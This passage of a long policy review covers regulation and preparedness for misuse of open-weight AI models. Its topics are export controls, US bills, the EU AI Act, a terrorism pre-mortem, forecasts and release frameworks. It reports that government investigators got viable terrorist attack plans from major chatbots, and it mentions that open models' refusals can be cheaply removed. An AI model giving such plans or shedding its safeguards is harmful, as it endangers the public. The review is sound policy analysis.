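| Export controls | Lifted from Anthropic's models on 30 June; restrictions on Chinese models still unresolved in August | American hosts and suppliers, but not existing copies |
| Antitrust safe harbour | A think tank's proposal of October 2026 | None; it would create American alternatives |
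| First Amendment | Unclear whether weights count as speech | May limit what the government can do to American hosts and users |

The Senate draft goes furthest. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. If it covers open models, it could stop an American company from publishing dangerous weights. The design requirement may matter as much as the power to block releases, because a developer that ignored how easily users can remove safeguards could hardly claim to have met it.

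Other bills have different aims. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of advanced models under a civilian agency. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), a discussion draft from June would create a federal framework and suspend some state laws. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

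None of the proposals to restrict unsafe models had become law by December 2026. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Transformer's November article *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely after the midterm elections, though it would still need Trump's signature.

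### Export controls and the companies that host models

Export controls are easier to apply to closed models than to open ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025, which controlled the export of some closed models' weights but excluded published weights. American export law generally does not cover public information, so a developer could avoid the control by publishing its model's weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

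Congress or the Commerce Department could change this for future American releases, but developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model. That would defeat the purpose of open release, according to another article in Just Security, and do little to prevent misuse inside the United States.

Officials have considered several measures for Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists an official warning against their use, an order making American hosts liable for security breaches, and the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American companies may not send controlled goods without a licence. Lawfare reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said sanctions are "on the table".

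The Commerce Department added Z.ai to the Entity List in January 2025. Listing can make it harder for a company to buy American chips, but it did not prevent Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 the following year.

Measures aimed at hosts look more promising. MacCarthy argues that most people get models from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud company's machines, and American law can reach both. He is responding to the journalist Tony Peng, who objects that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, since anyone abroad could still download the weights. MacCarthy compares such measures to gun control, which reduces harm although some criminals still get guns.

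MacCarthy's argument is stronger for GLM-5.3, which most people would have to run on rented machines, than for small models. A model that fits on a laptop can keep spreading from a single surviving copy. Losing access to American cloud services would be a serious obstacle for many GLM-5.3 users, but a much smaller one for a state or for criminals who run models on hijacked machines. A ban on hosting would also take GLM-5.3 away from the defenders who use it, who are more likely than attackers to obey the ban.

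### A reward for publishing, and the question of speech

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), published by the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, favours competing with Chinese models over blocking them. AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. The paper proposes granting this protection only to companies that publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. This "safe harbour" would not protect companies from liability for misuse.

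The proposal attaches a test to open release without creating a general licensing system. But it would bind only companies that want the protection, and a schedule creates pressure to pass models on time. The protection may also be hard to deliver. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) found that most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

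Any American law that stops publication may also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. The closest precedent is a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rule that he needed an export licence to publish encryption code. A panel of federal judges ruled in 1999 that the rule violated the First Amendment, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rule before a final decision.

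It is less clear that the First Amendment protects weights than that it protects code. Programmers can read code to learn how something works, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way, although researchers do study weights and publish what they find. The First Amendment also protects Americans' right to receive information, so the question extends to foreign models. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. An American who wanted to download a banned Chinese model might cite that case, though the government could answer that a hacking tool should be treated differently from a pamphlet.

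### The European rule

The European Union also exempts open models, but not those that pose "systemic risk". Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them. Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must document it whether it is open or closed. The developer must also test the model, including by simulated attacks, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

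The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications) to train a model. A common estimate of that number is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The 6 stands for about two operations per weight to process a token and four to work out how to adjust the weight. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 and puts it well above the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold, although the model was competitive with much costlier ones.

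Computation is therefore a rough guide to danger, and it is a poor measure of what a model has been trained to do. GLM-5.3 was far better at writing exploits than GLM-5.2, although the two share a base model. The European Commission can correct for this by designating a model below the threshold for its abilities, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk.

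These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

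The Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and offering a download counts. Z.ai would therefore have the same duties as a European company if GLM-5.3 qualified. But fining a company with little business in Europe may be difficult, and a recall would not reach files that people have already copied. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a person who modifies a model generally takes on the developer's duties only after using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who does only this takes on none of those duties.

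## The 2026 pre-mortem of an AI-enabled attack, and plans for being ready

Most of the tests and laws of 2026 are meant to prevent a disaster. In a pre-mortem, people assume the disaster has already happened and work out what led to it, which can make it easier to admit weaknesses while there is still time to fix them. Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich, on 15 October 2026. It covers attacks that use AI to hack computers or to make biological or chemical weapons.

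### What the pre-mortem predicts

The researchers call an attack major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. In an interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper explained that some AI laws use the same figures to define a critical incident. He hopes the work will help prevent such an attack or, if one happens, lead to a better-informed debate afterwards so that it does not happen again. Breaking Defense (2026) warns that a major attack would make heavy-handed regulation more likely, including compulsory surveillance and limits on distributing models.

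The pre-mortem examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack at different stages of a model's life. Recent cases include mistakes by all three. Of the ten most downloaded families of open language models in 2025, only OpenAI's came with a published test of what the model could do after hostile retraining. Hugging Face had still not cancelled access keys leaked in 2023 when the LameHug malware used them in 2025. The US government exempted open models from its review. None of these failures is enough to cause an attack by itself, but each removes a chance to stop one.

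The pre-mortem ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions. Casper said in the interview that he thinks it is fairly easy to predict how a very harmful attack might happen, because AI companies and government institutes already concentrate on biological, chemical and computer attacks. He also expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

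The prediction about which model attackers would use is harder to refute than it looks. If they used a closed model, people would probably conclude that its safeguards had been poor, because they had failed. To make the prediction testable, someone would have to define "poor" before the attack, for example as failing a named test. The prediction also doesn't specify whether attackers are more likely to use an open model or a closed one with poor safeguards, so if it came true, that would not show that open release is the greater danger.

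An attacker could well use a closed model. On 18 November the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks, including mass-casualty bombings in American cities and strikes on the electrical grid (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). The investigators did not carry out the plans, so the result shows that the safeguards failed but not how much the chatbots would have helped a real attacker.

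The bombings also show that the pre-mortem leaves out conventional attacks. Former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram told Juelich that they had begun using AI years ago, and Juelich reports that the group uses it in combat and in its daily operations. A group like this could kill more than 50 people with guns and explosives. Such an attack would not test the nine predictions, which concern only biological, chemical and computer attacks, even though just as many people would die. Breaking Defense therefore recommends that AI companies give conventional attacks about as much attention as chemical, biological and nuclear ones, and that they hire experts on terrorism.

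It may also become hard to say which attack was the first to be enabled by AI. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI to spread into everyday software and its effect on terrorism to build gradually. If so, almost every attacker will have used some AI, if only to translate a message or plan a route. Investigators will then have to ask whether the attack would have failed without AI.

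### Two ways for foresight to fail

Governments have ignored real threats and prepared for imaginary ones. *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Hummel, 2026), an article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, describes how the attacks of 11 September 2001 surprised senior American officials, although the CIA had warned them for months that al-Qaeda was planning something large. They were preoccupied with hostile states such as Iraq and did not believe that a group without a state could be a serious threat. According to the article, they made the opposite mistake after the attacks, when fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped lead the United States into war in Iraq, although terrorists only experimented with crude versions that killed few people.

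*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones the "Lucretius problem", after the Roman poet who observed that a river seems enormous to someone who has never seen a larger one. The paper divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Historical statistics cover only the first group.

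They propose a remedy borrowed from insurance. One team writes detailed scenarios of disasters. A separate team of underwriters, the people who price insurance policies, estimates how likely each one is and what it would cost. Decision-makers combine the estimates, and the teams repeat the process, so that each round moves some disasters from the unimagined group to the imagined one. Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard formula for total losses:

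X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

If disasters occur on average r times a year and cost m on average, the expected loss over t years is r × m × t. Someone who relies only on history will set r to zero for an attack that has never happened, which makes the expected loss zero no matter how terrible the attack would be. If underwriters instead give the attack a one-in-fifty chance each year and a cost of $20 billion, the expected loss is $400 million a year, which would justify spending a good deal on prevention.

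The same process can calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters may find that a frightening scenario depends on several unlikely events. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the teams independent. This is sensible, since people who have spent weeks writing a scenario may come to believe it.

American insurers already do part of this work. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, they have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never occurred. In the 2024 exercise, they had to estimate the property damage, business interruption and workers' medical costs from a hypothetical car bomb that spread radioactive material in Atlanta. They did not have to estimate how likely the attack was. Probability is the harder part of the proposal, and so far only a mathematical model supports the claim that underwriters could estimate it well for AI attacks.

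Detailed scenarios can also mislead. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, warn policymakers about the dangers of using fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI and other new technologies. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. If a scenario needs five things to go wrong and each has a 70% chance of doing so once the previous one has, the whole sequence has a 17% chance (0.7^5). Detail is still useful for finding places to intervene, because preventing any one of the five would stop the attack. The two Belfer scenarios are more useful for this purpose than as forecasts.

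Sceptics argue, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* does, that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical. This is a good reason to give the scenarios low probabilities, but ignoring them until terrorists demonstrate them would repeat the error that Carpenter and colleagues describe.

### What a panel of forecasters expects

Another way to estimate the risk is to ask many people for probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters" (people who have been unusually accurate in past forecasting contests), conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The table gives each group's median, the middle answer when all are put in order.

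| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050? | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| If so, will it happen by 2035? | 50% | 50% | Not reported |
| If so, will it happen by 2031? | 25% | 25% | Not reported |
| Will the US, UK or EU restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030? | 50% | 50% | Not reported |

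Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 31% chance of such an event by 2035 and a 16% chance by 2031. These figures are approximate because multiplying medians does not give an exact combined estimate.

The panel's 62% includes accidents, so it is not the probability of the attack in the pre-mortem. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, and people who deliberately use AI as a weapon ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. The financial threshold is also a hundred times higher than the pre-mortem's. The harm question does not distinguish open models from closed ones, so the answers cannot show how much harm open release would add.

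The panel also forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI. Reported losses more than doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025.

| Year | Experts' median if AI progress is slow | Experts' median if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Rapid progress would therefore raise the losses in 2031 by about half. But even $70 billion would mean slower growth than from 2022 to 2025, when losses rose by about 27% a year. At that rate, they would reach $87 billion in 2031. Three years is a short period to extrapolate from, and the total also rises when more victims report crimes, but the experts' median does not seem alarmist. In the rapid scenario, they saw a one-in-four chance of losses of at least $93 billion.

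The median expert estimated the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. Some of them expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything on that scale could happen, which means relying on deadly disasters as a warning.

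Nobody has a long record of predicting events like these, so even the superforecasters' past success is limited evidence that these forecasts are accurate. The forecasts were also soon out of date. The survey closed two days before the US government restricted Anthropic's models and more than two months before GLM-5.3 appeared. The restriction would not have counted as limiting a first release, because the models were already public.

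### Planning without a forecast

A government can prepare without knowing which attack will come. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points to Britain's experience with pandemics. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the country's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but its plans did not anticipate a disease, such as COVID-19, that people could spread without symptoms.

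Mengesha and colleagues would ask what a government must be able to do in many different crises. They chose four kinds: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each kind they picked scenarios that differ as much as possible on three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intended the harm, which gives eight combinations. They then rated how useful each government capability would be in each scenario. One of their measures is a "no-regret" score:

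score = number of scenarios in which A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2

A is 1 if the capability applies to the scenario and 0 if it does not. E is the capability's effectiveness, rated from 1 to 3, and X is the harm it does to other people, rated on the same scale. A capability scores highly if it helps in many scenarios without doing much harm in any of them. The scoring does not require estimating how likely each scenario is.

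In a small trial, mobilising government institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top of the capabilities by most methods. But when Mengesha and colleagues counted only capabilities that would stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions met the standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use met it in 32%. Existing agencies seemed better prepared for biological attacks and cyberattacks than for loss of control. These findings are tentative, as the researchers acknowledge. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves.

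Containment is important, which counts against open models because nobody can switch off every downloaded copy. Officials can at most approach the company that rents out the processors, if there is one.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues sort preparations by the point at which they interrupt the path from an ability to the harm it does. Society can try to avoid the harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. Their scheme takes for granted that the ability has spread, so it does not include safeguards inside the model. In simplified form:

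expected harm = P(harmful use) × P(damage if used) × size of the damage

Halving any one of the three terms halves the expected harm, and halving all three reduces it to an eighth. A government that does not know which kind of measure will work can therefore reduce its risk by investing in all of them.

| Aim | Examples | Who would pay | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the use | Criminal penalties, identity checks for people who rent powerful processors, removal of harmful files from hosting sites | Police, cloud companies, hosting sites | Poorly; banned files often reappear elsewhere, and nobody can count the people a law deters |
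| Defend against it | Repairing software, screening DNA orders, monitoring networks for intruders | Software makers, suppliers and operators, with public money for the poorest | Best of the three, though mostly in laboratories and simulations |
| Remedy the damage | Restoring computers from backups, treating casualties, compensating victims | Hospitals, insurers, governments | In other kinds of disaster, but hardly at all for AI attacks |

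Money for defence does the most good where it removes a bottleneck. Project Glasswing found far more flaws than maintainers had fixed by November 2026, so paying the maintainers of important free software to write and test fixes might do more good than paying for another search. For DNA screening, extra money would be better spent on checking suppliers than on improving the screening software.

Remedies get less attention, although they help whatever causes a disaster. A hospital that keeps backups disconnected from its network, and practises restoring them, can recover from a fire or from an attack by an AI agent or an ordinary criminal. A water company can train its staff to run the pumps by hand. These measures cost money every year and bring no visible benefit until something goes wrong, so small organisations tend to neglect them unless a regulator or insurer insists.

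Governments may also have to pay for part of the damage. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the US government reimburses insurers for much of what they pay out after a large attack that it certifies as terrorism. Uninsured businesses get nothing under the act, and a cyberattack may be hard to certify if the attackers stay anonymous. A recovery plan for AI attacks would need to settle beforehand whether uninsured businesses get help and whether anonymous attacks qualify.

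Researchers have begun to take this work more seriously. In July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published a new edition of the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It makes society's resilience a fourth main area of AI safety research, alongside assessing risks, building reliable systems and controlling them. They say they added it because growing misuse and malfunctions have shown that prevention is not enough. They also note that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so better preparation is no substitute for applying the safeguards developers already have.

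### Early warning and incident reports

Tests of closed models are the most useful source of warning. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* suggests that well-behaved closed models could themselves use their lead over open ones to warn people and help them prepare. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues put that lead at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

A warning is useful only if it reaches the people who can act on it in time. The results of the largest laboratory trial with beginners took six months to appear, which could use up the whole lead. Publishing a short summary quickly could therefore protect people better than a complete study later, as long as the summary leaves out details that would help an attacker.

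Someone also has to decide in advance what a given test result should trigger. AI companies have adopted "if-then" commitments, which require stronger safeguards for a model that crosses a threshold. Mengesha and colleagues observe that the thresholds differ substantially between companies and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. They want governments to make similar plans that state who will act, with what legal powers and what money. For example, a government could commit now to paying for emergency repairs at hospitals and water companies once a closed model can break into a well-defended network.

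Incident reports show which warnings have come true. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents. The proposed FRONTIER Act would introduce a similar duty in the United States and create a power to shut AI systems down in an emergency. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill permanently overrides state laws and gives enforcement to a single appointed official. If that official took no interest, nobody else could enforce the act.

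Laws that require developers to report incidents work poorly for open models because the developer usually does not know about the incident. The reports would have to come from victims, police forces and the companies that rent out processors. Investigators should record which model the attackers used, where it ran, and whether its safeguards had been removed. Mengesha and colleagues add that existing databases classify incidents by cause and harm but not by what would have helped, which limits their use for writing emergency plans.

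### Rehearsals

An exercise can expose an unworkable plan before anyone depends on it. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gathered more than 50 specialists from government and industry to talk through an attack on an AI system. In January 2025, after a second exercise, it published a guide to the information companies and agencies should share during such an incident. Sharing was voluntary. A discussion also cannot show how quickly a company would restore its computers.

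Britain's experience shows that a government can find weaknesses in its plans and still not fix them. In 2016 Exercise Cygnus simulated a severe influenza pandemic and found that the country's plans could not cope with one. The official inquiry into COVID-19 later criticised the government for failing to act on many of the lessons. In 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain assessed all 23 of its national capabilities for responding to emergencies and for the first time had a team look for flaws in the results. This was a broader test than a single exercise, but it was not designed specifically for AI.

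The choice of scenarios can also bias preparation. Of 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national planning, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism. AI exercises could be biased in a similar way if they always assumed a closed model. Officials would practise getting the developer to hand over the attacker's records and close the account, which it cannot do when the attacker has a private copy. At least one exercise should therefore involve a foreign developer's open model running on hijacked machines.

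### Three proposals for deciding on release

Preparation would be easier if developers published models only when society could cope with them. Three recent proposals address different parts of that decision.

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose tiered release, in which a model's openness depends on how safe it has been shown to be. Developers would publish a model's weights only with credible evidence that they could effectively reduce its risks. Independent evaluators would help set the standards, and governments would help enforce them. Unlike GPT-2, which was released in stages until it was fully open, a dangerous model might never reach the open tier.

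The proposal responds to a real weakness. One company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and outsiders cannot check whether either followed its own policy. Özcan and colleagues mention that Meta released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment of them under its safety framework. But tiers would require agreement on what evidence is sufficient, and a developer in a country that rejected the system could still publish.

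Zhang wants developers to write attacker profiles before testing a model, so that no one can choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results. Medical researchers register their methods before a trial for a similar reason. A model might be nearly useless to a lone beginner with a week to spare and very useful to a trained team with a year, a difference that a single score would hide. The profiles concern the evidence, and Zhang leaves open how much risk is acceptable, so even a perfect profile would not tell a developer whether to publish. Developers have not yet tried the profiles in real release decisions.

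The most detailed proposal is Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, issued in November 2026 by the consultancy Concordia AI and Z.ai, which publishes open models itself, including GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues started from an existing Chinese framework and looked for every measure that depends on the developer's continuing control, such as monitoring users or withdrawing a faulty version. They then looked for replacements that work without that control. The framework covers each stage from identifying risks to managing them after release, but applies only to open models whose dangerous abilities approach those of the best closed ones.

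It uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early signs of danger. To decide how much margin of safety an open model needs, developers consider where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how resilient society is. Tse and colleagues conclude that open models should trigger warnings at a lower level of ability than closed ones, because if a closed service blocks four out of five harmful attempts, an open copy without safeguards will let through five times as many.

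Including society's resilience is an improvement because it makes the decision depend on the state of defences as well as the model. It would also have made releasing GLM-5.3 in August 2026 hard to justify. The model could build browser exploits about as often as Claude Mythos Preview, and most of the flaws reported through Project Glasswing had not been repaired. Z.ai might argue that only well-resourced attackers could run such a large model, and Tse and colleagues say that the risk from the largest models is concentrated among them. But these attackers are also the most able to do serious damage.

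The framework is voluntary, and its developers say it does not resolve every tension between openness and safety. They acknowledge that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They left out loss of control over AI because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it more likely.

A developer could combine the three proposals, using Zhang's profiles to plan its tests, the framework to decide how much margin to allow, and the tiers to turn the result into a decision. Casper and colleagues found little research on safety tools specifically for open models, so many of these decisions would at first rest on weak tests. None of the proposals gives anyone the power to stop a developer that ignores the result.

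### Whether preparation excuses recklessness

Some people may worry that developers will take more risks if they expect others to deal with the consequences. A company that publishes a dangerous model gets the customers and the publicity, while hospitals, volunteers and taxpayers bear most of the burden of defence. The company could also cite a national preparedness plan as proof that the world was ready, even if nobody had carried it out.

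Developers have some reason to be careful. Özcan and colleagues argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that a single major misuse could turn public opinion against openness altogether. But this is a weak incentive for any one company, because all open developers would share the backlash. If ten of them suffered equally, the one responsible would bear only a tenth of the damage but keep all the benefit of publishing first.

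Refusing to prepare would leave the problem unsolved and harm the victims of an attack, who had no say in the release. They also need protection from foreign developers, stolen weights and badly guarded closed models. It would be better to make developers share the cost and to count only defences that already exist. For instance, a developer whose model can exploit a type of flaw could pay for repairs and delay the release until an agreed share of users had installed them. This would work only for developers who were legally required to do it or who depended on customers who insisted on it.

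### Attacks that favour the attacker

Preparation also has limits that money cannot remove. Zhang points out that an attacker may need to succeed only once, while defenders have to guard every way in. Defenders may also hesitate to let unreliable AI tools run the systems most likely to be attacked. Zhang cites an early poll of experts that suggests AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

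The balance varies with the kind of attack. Software makers can eventually repair a known flaw, but a new virus might spread for months before a vaccine was ready, however well governments had prepared. In the formula for expected harm, the chance that an attack with such a virus does damage would stay close to 1. Stocks of protective equipment and faster vaccine production would still reduce the damage, but if they halved the deaths from an attack that would otherwise kill ten million people, five million would still die.

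The main protection against abilities of this kind is to keep them scarce, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or not publishing the weights. Delay helps most when researchers can use the time to develop a defence, such as a vaccine that works against a whole family of viruses.

A useful plan would therefore list the abilities for which no adequate defence exists, and governments and developers would treat that list as the strongest reason to withhold a model. The trial by Mengesha and colleagues suggests something similar. The only capabilities a government needed in the very worst scenarios but not in those one level below were ways to contain computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. Governments can still restrict computing power after an open release, but they cannot contain a model that thousands of people have already copied.
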